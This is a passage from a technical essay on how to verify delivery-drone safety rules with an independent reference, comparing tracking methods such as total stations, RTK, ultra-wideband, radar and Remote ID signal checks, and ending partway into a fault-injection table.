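An angle error of 2 arcseconds, typical of a good instrument, shifts the measured position by 1 millimetre at 100 metres and 5 millimetres at 500 metres. The error grows when the drone is moving, because if the instrument measures the angles a millisecond before the distance, a drone at 12 m/s moves 12 millimetres in between. In practice, the error on a moving drone ranges from several millimetres to a few centimetres.

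Total stations are slow compared with motion capture, at around 5 to 20 measurements per second, and the closest approach can fall between two of them. If a drone at speed $v$ passes an obstacle at a distance $r$ and the measurements are $\Delta t$ apart, the smallest distance on record can be as large as

$$\sqrt{r^2 + (v\,\Delta t/2)^2}$$

If a tracker takes ten measurements per second, a drone that passes 1.40 metres from a person at 12 m/s can appear to come no closer than 1.52 metres, just above a 1.5-metre minimum. At 200 measurements per second, the closest measured distance is 1.40 metres.

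The instrument loses the prism when a building or the drone's own body blocks its view. It can also fail to turn fast enough, since a drone passing 20 metres away at 12 m/s requires a turn of 34 degrees per second. The instrument measures only the prism's position, so if the prism hangs 20 centimetres from the drone's centre, the oracle also needs the drone's attitude to correct for the offset. If it uses the drone's own estimate, an attitude error of 5 degrees adds nearly 2 centimetres of position error. This is harmless with a 10-metre limit, but developers should know that the oracle then depends on the drone's estimate.

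Ground cameras can track a drone without a prism or markers. Suppose each camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. At 100 metres, one pixel covers 2.6 centimetres, so an error of one pixel displaces the drone sideways by that much. Distance is harder to measure. With two cameras a distance $b$ apart and a drone at a distance $z$, an angle error $\delta\theta$ in one camera changes the computed distance by about

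$$\delta z \approx \frac{z^2\,\delta\theta}{b}$$

With cameras 20 metres apart, the same one-pixel error becomes 13 centimetres. A third camera at the side of the site would reduce it.

A lidar on the ground measures distance directly, usually to within a few centimetres per point, but it gets few points from a small, distant object. Beams 0.1 degrees apart are 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so about six fit across a drone one metre wide. Cameras and lidars also record people, whereas a total station measures only what carries a prism. Fog impairs cameras and lidars on the ground as well as the drone's own cameras. If the ground software uses the same neural network as the drone, it may miss the same people.

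### Radio ranging and radar

Radio ranging works in the dark and often in fog. In the short-range version, called ultra-wideband, fixed radios around the site exchange brief pulses with a tag on the drone or on a person. A fixed radio measures the time from sending a pulse to receiving the reply, subtracts the tag's known delay and computes

$$d = \frac{c\,(t_{\text{round}} - t_{\text{reply}})}{2}$$

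where $c$ is the speed of light. An error of a billionth of a second changes the distance by 15 centimetres. With distances to at least four well-placed radios, the software can compute a position, typically to within 10 to 30 centimetres over areas up to about 100 metres across. If a body or a wall blocks the direct path, the pulse arrives late by another route, and the tag appears farther away than it is.

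Over longer distances, ground stations can locate an aircraft by comparing when its radio signal reaches each of them. For stations at $s_i$ and $s_j$,

$$\lVert p - s_i \rVert - \lVert p - s_j \rVert = c\,(t_i - t_j)$$

This method, multilateration, doesn't use the position the aircraft broadcasts, but it needs closely synchronised clocks. If two stations' clocks disagree by 10 billionths of a second, the calculated difference between their distances to the aircraft is wrong by 3 metres.

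In *sUAS Position Estimation and Fusion in GPS-Degraded and GPS-Denied Environments*, Larson used such a system to track a drone and a crewed aircraft through their transponders, the radios that reply to air traffic control, while simulating poor or missing GPS. The software combined the multilateration results with the positions that the aircraft broadcast. This would make an oracle depend on the drone's own position data again, although it makes sense for an air traffic display. If both sources have equal weight, a 30-metre error in the broadcast position shifts the combined position by 15 metres. An oracle should use the multilateration result before the software combines it with anything from the drone.

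Test-range radar needs no equipment on the drone. It measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, and direction from the angle of its antenna. The sideways error grows with distance, so an angle error of half a degree becomes 8.7 metres at 1 kilometre. The FAA's advisory circular AC 450.167-1 (2022), tracking guidance for rocket launch companies, lists other limits. Radar has a minimum working distance, and terrain or buildings can block its view. At long range, it also has difficulty distinguishing neighbouring objects unless they carry beacons that answer its pulses. Radar is therefore better suited to checking a large geofence than a 10-metre separation from a person.

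### Why centimetre-level satellite positioning still shares GNSS

Real-time kinematic positioning, or RTK, improves the accuracy of a satellite position from metres to centimetres. An ordinary receiver times a coded signal from each satellite. An RTK receiver also measures the phase of the radio wave that carries the code. The main GPS wave is 19 centimetres long, and a receiver can measure its phase to about a hundredth of a cycle, or 2 millimetres. What it can't measure directly is the number of whole waves between the satellite and itself:

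$$\lambda\varphi = \rho + \lambda N + \text{errors}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $\varphi$ the measured phase in cycles, $\rho$ the distance to the satellite and $N$ an unknown whole number.

A second receiver, the base station, stands at a surveyed point and sends its measurements to the drone. Subtracting these from the drone's measurements removes the satellites' clock errors and, within about 10 kilometres of the base station, most of the atmospheric delay. The software then searches for the whole numbers that fit all the satellites at once. The horizontal position is usually within 1 to 2 centimetres if these numbers are right, but a single wrong one can shift it by decimetres while the receiver still reports a precise fix.

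A separate RTK receiver on the drone can expose errors in the drone's odometry, its filter and its own receiver, but jamming and reflections can still affect both receivers because they use the same satellite signals. Spoofing often prevents the RTK software from finding the whole numbers of wavelengths it needs for a precise fix, because the false signals do not match the measurements from a base station that receives the real ones. Losing the precise fix is therefore a useful warning. But many receivers then switch to ordinary positioning and report the false position, so an oracle should treat a lost RTK fix as missing data.

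The base station can also be a common cause of error. If someone enters its coordinates 5 metres too far east, every receiver that uses its corrections will report positions 5 metres too far east, though still precise to centimetres. A crew can find this error by checking the drone's reported position on a surveyed mark before take-off.

How independent RTK is of the drone's own position estimate depends on how the drone navigates. To test odometry meant for use between tall buildings, developers can fly the drone under open sky with the autopilot's satellite input switched off and use RTK to record the drift. GNSS errors then cannot affect the autopilot, so RTK is an independent reference.

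Aviation has long used satellite positioning as a reference when the reference doesn't need to be independent of GNSS. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research institute, wrote requirements for using differential GPS, a less precise relative of RTK, to record an aircraft's position during noise certification. These tests need to establish where the aircraft was when the microphones recorded it, not whether its GPS was right. Being accurate enough for noise certification therefore doesn't make the same equipment a suitable reference for a spoofing test.

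### Where people and obstacles really are

Checking the separation rule also requires the true positions of people. A mannequin is the easiest stand-in. The crew measures its position with a total station, and it stays there while the drone flies past as often and as closely as the test requires. Developers can lay it in deep shade or half under a bush, where detectors do worst, without endangering anyone. A plain mannequin is no warmer than its surroundings, so it needs heating if the drone carries a thermal camera. It has to move on a rail or trolley if the test involves people walking.

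Volunteers are more realistic. Each can carry an ultra-wideband tag or an RTK receiver, and indoors they can wear motion-capture markers. The equipment must not make them easier to detect, as the bright vest did in Venkat and Anjali's tests, because the test would then measure how well the drone detects the equipment rather than people. A tag also tracks only one point on the body, and an outstretched hand may be 80 centimetres closer to the drone than the tag is.

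Fixed cameras on masts or roofs can record people who carry no tracking device, and cameras at ground level can record those under trees. Labellers should go through this video without seeing the drone's detections, because someone who starts from the drone's boxes and corrects them can easily overlook a person the detector missed. A headcount at the gate gives a further check. If twelve people entered the site and the labels show eleven, one person is missing from the labels, though the count can't show where that person was.

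Positions from different systems need a common coordinate frame. If motion capture tracks the drone and RTK tracks the volunteer, a 40-centimetre offset between the two frames can cause an error of up to 40 centimetres in the measured distance between them. Measuring the position of one object with both systems before the flight reveals the offset.

Obstacles at the site also need to be surveyed. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes one team's drones in an underground search contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The team compared the maps its drones built on board with a true map of the course. In the final's prize round, drift in a featureless corridor corrupted one drone's map so that it showed no way out, and the drone hovered until its battery ran out. An oracle using that map would have measured clearance to walls in the wrong places. Another drone hit a metal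 rod that stuck out of a wall, and a third collided with a walking robot. A detailed survey could include the rod, but the robot would need its own tracker because it moves.

### The precedent in rocket launches

Rocket safety crews faced the same problem long before delivery drones existed. If a rocket's guidance system has the wrong position, the rocket can head for a town while its own data show a normal flight. The crew that decides whether to destroy it therefore needs position data from a source other than the guidance system.

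The FAA's *Support systems* (2012), section 417.307 of the old US launch regulations, required at least two sources of position data that were independent of each other, with the condition that "at least one source must be independent of any vehicle guidance system". If a crew used the guidance system as a source, they had to validate its data with a source independent of anything that aided the guidance before they could base a decision to destroy the rocket on it. A motion-capture system that feeds a drone its position would not qualify as that independent source, because it aids the drone's guidance.

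That text is no longer in force, because the FAA removed part 417 on March 10, 2026, after a five-year transition during which the old and new rules applied side by side. Licensed commercial launches now fall under part 450, which sets goals and leaves more of the method to the operator. Section 450.167 requires operators to measure and record the vehicle's position and velocity in real time, but doesn't mention independence from guidance. Section 450.145 requires companies that need a highly reliable flight safety system to submit their procedures for validating the tracking data used in a decision to abort.

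The call for independent sources now appears mainly in the FAA's 2022 guidance, which is voluntary and describes one acceptable way to comply. It recommends at least two independent sources and counts a source as independent if it is electrically, mechanically and structurally separate from the others. This definition is too weak for a drone, because two GPS receivers with separate wiring and batteries would meet it and still accept the same false signal. The old rule's wording about systems that aid the guidance is the better model.

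Other parts of the guidance fit drones well. No single failure in a tracking source should make an abnormal flight look normal, and the guidance lists Kalman filters and forward prediction as possible causes. A filter that loses its data can keep predicting a normal path, so under the guidance, every sample should also be a new measurement, not a repeat or an extrapolation.

It also allows a crew to rely on one source alone if an independent source agreed with it before dropping out. After a shock such as the separation of a rocket stage, the crew needs to verify the remaining source again. A drone crew could apply the same rule after a hard landing, which can shift a prism or an antenna.

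The guidance suggests an accuracy of only 250 feet (76 metres) near the launch site, which is far too coarse for a street. A crew keeping a rocket away from a town can accept that error as long as the rocket's guidance system does not share it. A drone test needs tracking that is independent of the drone's own sensors and has an error well below the safety margin. This is easier to achieve over a test site than over a launch range hundreds of kilometres long.

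### The methods compared

These figures are typical of good equipment in good conditions. Whatever the tracking method, if the oracle and the drone load the fence from the same file, they also share any errors in it.

| Method | What it measures | Accuracy | Range | What it can still share with the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true state | Everything in the simulated world | Exact | Whole simulated area | The simulator's models of sensors and surroundings |
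| Motion capture | Position and attitude of marked objects | 0.1–2 mm | 10–20 m | Everything, if the drone flies on the feed |
| Robotic total station | Position of one prism | Several mm to a few cm | Several hundred metres | The drone's attitude, if used to correct the prism's offset |
| Ground cameras | Positions of drones and people | 3–15 cm at 100 m | 100–200 m | Fog, darkness and the detector, if both use the same network |
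| Ground lidar | Positions of drones and people | A few cm per point | About 100 m | Fog and heavy rain |
| Ultra-wideband | Positions of tags | 10–30 cm | About 100 m | The fixed radios, if the drone navigates by them |
| Multilateration | Position of a transponder | Several metres | Kilometres | The transponder and its power supply |
| Test-range radar | Distance and direction | Several metres at 1 km | Kilometres | The drone's broadcast position, if the software combines the two |
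| Separate RTK receiver | Position of an antenna | 1–2 cm | About 10 km from the base | Satellite signals and possibly the base station |
| Surveyed mannequin | Position of a stand-in for a person | About 1 cm | Whole site | The drone's coordinate frame, if the survey uses it |

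## Remote ID and radar in everyday operation

No company will put a total station beside every street its drones fly over. On an ordinary delivery, the cheapest outside record of the flight is the Remote ID message that the drone broadcasts. The message contains the drone's own estimate of its position, so it gives an oracle no independent evidence. An oracle can get that evidence from the radio signal carrying the message, because the signal's strength, arrival time and direction depend on the drone's actual position.

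### What Remote ID broadcasts

Remote ID is a kind of electronic number plate, which the United States and the European Union require for most drones. At least once a second, the drone sends a short message by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi that any suitable phone in range can read. According to Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026), in *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the American version contains:

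- a serial number or a temporary session number
- the drone's latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the position and altitude of the control station
- the time of the position measurement
- whether the drone has an emergency

The position in a Remote ID broadcast is self-reported and normally comes from the drone's GNSS receiver or the autopilot's state estimate. Some add-on transmitters have their own GNSS receiver, which could expose a fault in the drone's receiver or filter, but false satellite signals would mislead both receivers.

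When a 30-metre position error takes the delivery drone over the playground, Remote ID broadcasts the same false position that the autopilot uses. Even a hundred receivers along the route would all record that false position.

Even a working Remote ID transmitter gives an oracle only coarse position data. American rules require the broadcast position to be within 100 feet (30 metres) of the true one 95% of the time, so the error in this example could fall within the permitted accuracy. At one message a second, a drone that passes 8 metres from a person at 12 m/s can also broadcast positions that are never closer than 10 metres to the person.

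*Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites a study in which some transmitters that met the federal standard had only a fraction of the range of others. An oracle that relies on ground receivers therefore has to treat a missing message as missing data, not as evidence that the drone stayed away.

### What a signature can prove

American rules don't require Remote ID messages to carry proof of who sent them. In *TBRD*, Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025) designed a way for small transmitters to add this proof.

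It uses a chain of secret keys, one for each second of the flight. Before take-off, the pilot's phone picks the last key at random and computes the earlier ones backwards:

$$K_{i-1} = h(K_i)$$

Here $h$ is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The phone sends $K_0$ to a trusted server and loads the flight's keys onto the drone. In second $i$, the drone broadcasts its data with a short code computed from the data and $K_i$. It releases $K_i$ one second later. An observer can then check the code by recomputing it, and check the key by applying $h$ to it $i$ times, which should give $K_0$. A forger would have needed $K_i$ before the drone released it.

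On a microcontroller common in Remote ID transmitters, computing the code took 10 milliseconds. An ordinary digital signature of similar strength took 1.2 seconds, too slow for a message every second. Veara and colleagues also simulated four drones that used one another's broadcasts to avoid collisions. The drones changed course to avoid five fake drones when broadcasts were not authenticated, but ignored ten fake drones when they were.

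This protects the record an oracle uses from outsiders who insert false messages, but not from the drone's own errors, because a drone with a false fix computes a valid code for the wrong position. Veara and colleagues explicitly exclude GPS spoofing from their design. The signed lidar readings in Certified Control have the same limit.

Satellite signals can also be authenticated, before the drone calculates its position from them. Galileo has used the same key-release method since July 2025, so a suitable receiver can reject forged navigation data. Someone who records genuine signals and retransmits them late can still shift the calculated position.

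### Comparing signal strength with the claimed position

Every Remote ID receiver already measures signal strength, which changes with the drone's true position. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this measurement can reveal about that position.

Their model for the power that receiver $k$ measures from message $n$ is

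$$r_{k,n} = \beta - 10\,\gamma \log_{10} d_{k,n} + w_{k,n}$$

where $r$ is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels is a factor of ten, and $d$ is the true distance. The constant $\beta$ combines the transmit power with fixed gains and losses. The exponent $\gamma$ describes how fast the signal fades with distance; in empty space it is 2. The last term, $w$, is random variation, caused for instance by obstacles, with standard deviation $\sigma$.

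A single signal-strength reading is a poor guide to a drone's distance. In the simulations, $\gamma$ is 2.34 and $\sigma$ is 3.4 decibels, so an error of one $\sigma$ changes the estimated distance by about 40%. Remote ID messages also don't include the transmit power, so a weak signal could come from a distant drone or from a weak transmitter nearby.

Software can still compare the receivers' readings by plotting each one against the logarithm of the distance from its receiver to the claimed position. If the claims are true, the points scatter around a straight line, whatever $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are. The points deviate systematically from the line if the drone is somewhere else.

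The test looks for that pattern. It works out how the readings would change if the true position were slightly east or north of the claimed one, and removes any part of the change that a different $\beta$ or $\gamma$ could explain. This leaves two patterns, which form the columns of a matrix $Q$ after scaling. The test statistic measures how strongly the readings $r$ contain them:

$$T = \frac{\lVert Q^{\mathsf T} r \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

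For a truthful drone, $T$ follows a known distribution (chi-squared with two degrees of freedom) for any number of messages and nearly any arrangement of receivers. The threshold for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is therefore $-2\ln\alpha$, or 13.8 for a rate of 0.1%. Earlier detectors needed new simulations at every site to find their threshold.

Dickerson and colleagues simulated six receivers on a circle with a radius of 600 metres. A drone flew among them at 12 m/s for 20 seconds and broadcast positions 200 metres from its true ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected the mismatch in 67% of runs. A slower method, which searched possible positions for the best fit, reached 70%. Even a detector given the offset in advance could reach at most 85%.

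An older approach did far worse. It estimates the transmitter's position and raises an alarm if the estimate is too far from the claimed position. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 1% of the false positions, which is no better than chance. The estimates were so unstable that they were sometimes off by 2 kilometres for drones reporting their correct positions.

An offset of 200 metres is large at street scale. For small offsets, the evidence grows roughly with the square of the offset. Scaling the simulated result down to 30 metres implies that the test would detect the error within 20 seconds less than 1% of the time. A 90% detection rate would require about 20 minutes of messages from the same area, but the delivery drone's 3-kilometre flight takes just over four minutes. Signal strength could therefore show that a drone was in the wrong neighbourhood, but it is poorly suited to determining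 which side of a fence the drone was on.

### The limit on signal strength, and what raises it

When the transmit power is unknown, larger errors are easier to detect only up to a point. If the claimed position is very far away, the claimed distances to all the receivers are nearly equal. The software can then account for most of the mismatch by assuming a different transmit power, and for part of the rest by assuming that the signal fades at a different rate.

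Dickerson and colleagues measure the remaining evidence with a number that must reach 19.1 before any such test can detect 90% of false positions at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. They found these limits for very large errors, with 20 messages and the least favourable direction.

| What the verifier knows | Limit on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Neither transmit power nor rate of fading | 15.9 |
| Transmit power only | 141 |
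| Both | None |

In the first case, the test falls short however large the error is. A plausibility check can cover part of this gap. For example, a Bluetooth receiver with a range of a few kilometres can reject a reported position 50 kilometres away.

Adding the transmit power to the Remote ID message would raise the limit ninefold. This would be especially useful when a drone reports a wrong position because of a GNSS error rather than deliberate falsification, since the error wouldn't affect the reported transmit power.

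The placement of the receivers matters as much as their number, because the evidence comes from differences between their distances to the drone. There are no such differences when the drone is at the centre of a ring of receivers. The best radius for the ring was 1 to 1.17 times the drone's ground distance from the centre, and a ring half or twice that radius needed 4 to 11 times as many messages. To watch a fence 200 metres from the middle of a school, an operator would put the receivers about 200 to 230 metres from the middle.

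The check also works better when the drone is moving. With six receivers, 20 messages were enough to rule out undetectable errors of unlimited size at 69% of positions inside the ring for a moving drone, but at only 55% for a hovering one. Three receivers could never rule them out for a hovering drone. Drones hover while delivering parcels, so the check is weakest when they are closest to people.

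All these results are simulated, and real streets will probably be harder. The model treats the random variation in each reading as independent, but a building can block one receiver for many seconds. It also assumes an antenna that transmits equally in all directions, while a real drone's body and battery weaken the signal on some sides. If the variation doubles, the number of messages needed quadruples.

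A mismatch doesn't show why the claimed position is wrong. Dickerson and colleagues describe an aircraft that falsifies its position by a constant offset, but a drone with an honest operator produces the same offset when it repeats a false satellite fix. An oracle can mark both flights as undecided or unsafe without establishing the cause. Investigators who need the cause could check other drones nearby. If several operators' drones show the same displacement at the same time, interference is more likely than a lie.

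The receivers' own positions must also be correct. Webb and colleagues use neighbouring drones as receivers and need at least four, because they solve for three coordinates and the transmit power. In their simulated delivery fleet, this led to fewer near collisions than trusting every broadcast. But drones usually get their positions from GNSS, so false signals that shift the whole fleet equally would go unnoticed, as in Park and Yoo's tests. Receivers fixed to surveyed points on the ground avoid this problem.

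### Arrival times and directions

Multilateration, which locates a transmitter from differences in arrival time, also works on Remote ID signals if the receivers' clocks agree closely enough. For each pair of receivers, an oracle can check whether the difference in arrival times matches the difference between their distances to the claimed position, without computing a position itself. A position error of 30 metres changes that difference in distance by at most 60 metres, or 200 nanoseconds of signal travel time.

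Whether receivers can measure that depends on the signal. A receiver can time a signal to roughly one divided by its bandwidth, and better if the signal is strong. Bluetooth is about 1 megahertz wide, so the timing is good to about a millionth of a second, in which the signal travels 300 metres. For Wi-Fi, at 20 megahertz, the equivalent distance is 15 metres. Multilateration could therefore expose the delivery drone's error if the drone broadcasts by Wi-Fi, but Bluetooth would require strong signals and a lot of averaging. Reflections from buildings add delays that averaging doesn't remove.

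Calculating a drone's full position takes at least four receivers, because the time of transmission is unknown as well as the three coordinates. If all the receivers are near ground level, height is the least accurate coordinate. This matters little for a geofence drawn on a map, but a lot for a height limit.

Direction finding needs less precise clocks, because all the antennas belong to one receiver. A signal arriving at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead travels farther to one of two antennas than to the other, which produces a phase difference of

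$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{2\pi b \sin\theta}{\lambda}$$

with $b$ the distance between the antennas and $\lambda$ the wavelength, about 12 centimetres for Remote ID. At 500 metres, a sideways error of 30 metres changes the bearing by 3.4 degrees. A good antenna array in the open can measure that, but between buildings the strongest signal may be a reflection from a wall. One station also can't detect an error along its own line of sight. Two stations with crossing lines can.

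### How airliners check ADS-B reports

Crewed aircraft have reported their own positions for longer than drones have. Many broadcast their GNSS position, altitude and velocity about once a second through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). "Dependent" means the report relies on the aircraft's own navigation.

An airliner's collision-avoidance system can measure the distance to another aircraft by sending a signal to that aircraft's transponder and timing the reply. Constant signalling crowds the radio frequency, so some systems rely mostly on ADS-B broadcasts and check them against their own measurements, a method called hybrid surveillance. The system accepts a broadcast only if the distance it implies is within roughly 300 metres of the measured distance and the bearing and altitude also match approximately.

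The system repeats the checks about once a minute for distant traffic, then every ten seconds as the other aircraft gets closer. Once the other aircraft is near in both distance and height, the system stops relying on that aircraft's broadcasts and measures the range itself every second. A drone oracle could similarly accept a self-reported position in the middle of a wide corridor and require an outside measurement near the fence.

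The 300-metre tolerance suits aircraft that are kilometres apart, but it would miss the delivery drone's 30-metre error. The comparison is also relative, so it passes when interference shifts both aircraft's positions equally. That result is correct for avoiding a collision, but the comparison doesn't detect that both aircraft are in the wrong place.

Most small drones couldn't take part anyway. Remote ID only transmits and doesn't answer signals, so another aircraft can't time a reply. US rules generally bar small drones from broadcasting ADS-B, partly because large numbers of them could overload the frequency. GAO reports that the FAA has funded a collision-avoidance system for small drones, but that work to adapt the technology for flights beyond the pilot's sight is at an early stage.

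### What ground radar can see

Radar needs no cooperation from the drone, which makes it the most independent of these methods. Besides distance and bearing, it measures the Doppler shift, a change in the echo's frequency that gives the speed $v_r$ towards or away from the radar:

$$f_D = \frac{2v_r}{\lambda}$$

A drone approaching a 24.5-gigahertz radar at 12 m/s shifts the echo's frequency by about 2,000 hertz. Radar usually measures distance more accurately than the other parts of a drone's position. With a band 200 megahertz wide, it can separate objects 75 centimetres apart in distance. But a bearing error of one degree shifts the drone's measured position sideways by 9 metres at a distance of 500 metres and by 35 metres at 2 kilometres. The radar could therefore expose a 30-metre sideways error in the drone's own position estimate at 500 metres, but not reliably at 2 kilometres.

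Small drones return weak radar echoes. A small quadcopter's radar cross-section, its effective size as a reflector, typically measures around 0.01 to 0.1 square metres, compared with a square metre or more for a light aircraft. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that detects a light aircraft at 10 kilometres would detect a drone that reflects a hundredth as much at about 3 kilometres. Makers of compact radars generally quote a range of one to a few kilometres for a small quadcopter, and a large delivery drone should be detectable from farther away.

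Radar figures measured on open ground don't apply in a town, because buildings, trees and traffic also return echoes, known as clutter. The radar removes most clutter by ignoring anything with almost no Doppler shift. This filter can also remove a hovering drone, or one that flies straight across the beam, unless the radar picks up the separate echoes from its propellers. Cars are harder to filter out because they move as fast as drones.

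Radar can confuse gulls with small drones because the two can be similar in speed and echo strength. Wings and propellers leave different Doppler patterns, but only a strong enough echo shows them. A strict filter makes the radar miss drones, and a loose one makes it report birds as drones.

Buildings also block the radar's view of anything flying behind them. Suppose the radar is 5 metres above the ground and a 20-metre building stands 100 metres away. The line of sight over the roof rises 15 metres in every 100, so the building hides a drone flying behind it at 60 metres once the drone is more than about 370 metres from the radar. When the drone descends to 4 metres to drop a parcel, an ordinary house is enough to hide it.

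Even a perfect track of the drone would be enough to check only the geofence rule. The separation rule also depends on where people are, which radar can't confirm. It may detect someone walking across an open field, but not someone sitting in a garden behind a hedge, so checking that rule still requires cameras or another sensor that can detect people.

Matching radar tracks to flights can reintroduce the drone's own position error. Software often labels a track by looking for the nearest Remote ID position within a set distance, say 20 metres. If the drone's reported position is wrong by 30 metres, the software finds no match and lists an unidentified object near a drone with no radar echo. An operator might delete the object as a bird and blame the missing echo on poor coverage, but together they are evidence of the position error that the oracle is meant to detect. Matching by take-off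 time and route shape would preserve more of this evidence.

The practical objections to ground radar are cost and coverage. Participants in GAO's interviews said that ground radars can have a short range and are hard to move, although one public safety operator valued them because they work at night. In *FCC Modernizes Drone Communications, Detection Rules*, Kurz reports that the Federal Communications Commission opened the 24.45–24.65 gigahertz band to ground radar that tracks unauthorised or dangerous drones near places such as airports, prisons and stadiums. Cole (2026), in *FCC Opens 450 MHz Band For Aviation Safety Data Links*, dates the vote to November 19. These radars might cover a school near one of those places, but they won't cover most delivery routes.

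### What Part 108 would require

Part 108 is the FAA's planned rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. On December 3, 2026, four days before the deadline, AVweb reported that the final version was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July 10. Until the rule takes effect, operators need individual waivers, and the FAA had approved more than 1,000 by December 2025. The provisions below come from the August 2025 proposal and could still change.

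The proposal would require operators to be able to determine each drone's location and altitude throughout a flight and to keep records of both, as GAO describes. Drones would also have to broadcast Remote ID, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*.

The proposal also provides for conformance monitoring, which checks flights against their declared plans. If $V_t$ is the block of airspace that the operator has declared for time $t$, the monitor checks whether

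$$\hat{p}_t \in V_t$$

This is a geofence that moves with the flight, and as with the fixed geofence, it matters whether the monitor checks the drone's true position or an estimate. In drone traffic management today, the position usually comes from the drone's own telemetry. A live feed of the drone's state estimate would also appear to satisfy the proposed duty to know its location. Such a monitor would catch a drone that the wind had blown off its route, provided that the reported position was correct. It would not flag the flight over the playground, because the position estimate was wrong.

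Specialised data companies would do the monitoring and would need certification under another new rule, Part 146 (FLYING, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*). Operators could also do the monitoring themselves (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*). At present, the FAA only issues letters of acceptance for such services (AIN, *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line*, 2026).

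A separate company has its own software and staff, but it still relies on the drone's data if it receives the drone's own position. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, a form for companies that apply to provide these services now, requires a report from an accepted test system. Passing the test can show that a service correctly handles the positions it receives, but not that those positions are right.

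The other disputed part of the proposal concerns separation from crewed aircraft. Drones would have to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position, but only in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. In most other places, an aircraft that isn't broadcasting would have to give way to the drone, unless the aircraft was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

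A drone and its oracle share another blind spot if both take their list of aircraft from ADS-B. Most of the waivers that GAO examined rely on ADS-B reception to detect other aircraft, but a glider without an electrical system can't carry ordinary ADS-B equipment. If such a glider flies close to the drone, it won't appear on the list, and the oracle will pass the flight.

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the debate in January, reports that more than half of roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right of way. Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that Amazon wants every drone under Part 108 to carry equipment to detect and avoid obstacles and other aircraft. Its competitor Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, opposes a requirement to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, because of the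 added weight and complexity.

*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, objects to linking the requirement to population. The number of people below a route affects how much harm a falling drone could do, but is a poor guide to how likely the drone is to meet another aircraft. CSIS would require independent detection wherever drones have a meaningful chance of meeting aircraft that don't broadcast. This seems a better criterion, since crop dusters fly low over nearly empty fields.

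The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, eventually to share their positions electronically, with the first capabilities in place by about 2035. GAO's main criticism, in February 2026, was that the agency had not specified who would do what, or by when, to let drones and other aircraft communicate with and avoid one another. GAO recommended that the FAA specify this, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

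Such a network would reveal many aircraft that drones can't detect today, and the glider pilot might appear on it by carrying a cheap portable transmitter. But if the shared positions all come from GNSS, one source of interference could make many of them wrong at once. FAA officials told GAO that drones that use a camera, an acoustic sensor or ground radar in addition to ADS-B could still detect other aircraft during GPS spoofing or jamming.

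## Testing an oracle's independence and scoring flights with it

An oracle that uses ground radar can still depend on the drone, for example if its software labels radar tracks by their distance from the Remote ID position. Developers can look for such shared inputs by reviewing the design, then deliberately introduce errors and compare the oracle's results with an external reference.

### Tracing each input to its source

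Antonante and colleagues draw a perception system as a graph, with arrows from each module to its outputs and from each output to the modules that use it. Developers can draw an oracle the same way, tracing each value in its formulas back to something physical, such as a radio signal, light, air pressure or an employee typing in a number. They can then do the same for the drone and mark every place where the two graphs meet.

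Suppose the delivery company has added a scoring unit that has its own satellite receiver but takes everything else from the drone's log and settings.

| Value the oracle uses | Where it comes from | Does the drone use it too? | Error that would reach both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | Satellite signals, through the unit's own receiver | The signals, but not the receiver | Spoofing or reflections |
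| Height | Barometer and GNSS, through the drone's filter | Yes | A wrong height estimate |
| Positions of people | Light, through the drone's camera and detector | Yes | A missed person |
| Fence corners | A file that an employee drew on a map | Yes | A misplaced corner |
| Zero point for height | The home position stored at take-off | Yes | A height limit that is too high |
| Coordinate frame | A setting in the planning software | Yes | A rotated or shifted frame |
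| Time of each detection | The autopilot's clock | Yes | A delay between an image and its time stamp |
| Safety margin | Braking distance at the drone's estimated speed | Yes | A speed estimate that is too low |
| Confidence threshold | A settings file | Yes | Discarded faint detections |
| End of the flight | The drone's own landing signal | Yes | A false landing, after which scoring stops |

The new receiver makes one of the ten values partly independent.

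The table includes the safety margin because an oracle can apply the wrong limit as well as measure the wrong distance. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied the automatic tests of an air traffic control simulator. One test checked that an aircraft circling in a holding pattern kept within 6% of the correct width. A deliberate fault lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% narrower, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width from the aircraft's own speed. When Canedo took the speed from the published procedure instead, the tests caught 8 more of 46 deliberate faults with no new checks. Canedo also changed a sound set of tests to read a value from the code they were testing, and they then caught 14 of 19 faults instead of 18.

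Sharing a value did not always do harm. Canedo corrected six shared values, and two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 extra faults caught. Developers can therefore use tracing to find where to test an oracle, but not to judge how much each shared input matters. All the results come from one system, whose author also wrote the tests.

Settings can also be out of date. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports that PX4 checks a mission against the geofence before the flight but doesn't check it again if the operator uploads a new fence. PX4 can also accept a new home position inside a no-fly zone, and the drone may then fly there when it returns home. An oracle with the current fence and a correct position would catch both errors, but it would repeat them if it treated the autopilot's approval as proof of a legal route.

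### Injecting faults

In one possible test, the planned route runs 8 metres inside the fence, and a mannequin stands 4 metres from the drone's path. Developers can inject faults into this setup in a simulator, or on a closed range with a fence that exists only in software.

| Injected fault | What the drone does | Oracle that shares the faulty input | Independent oracle |
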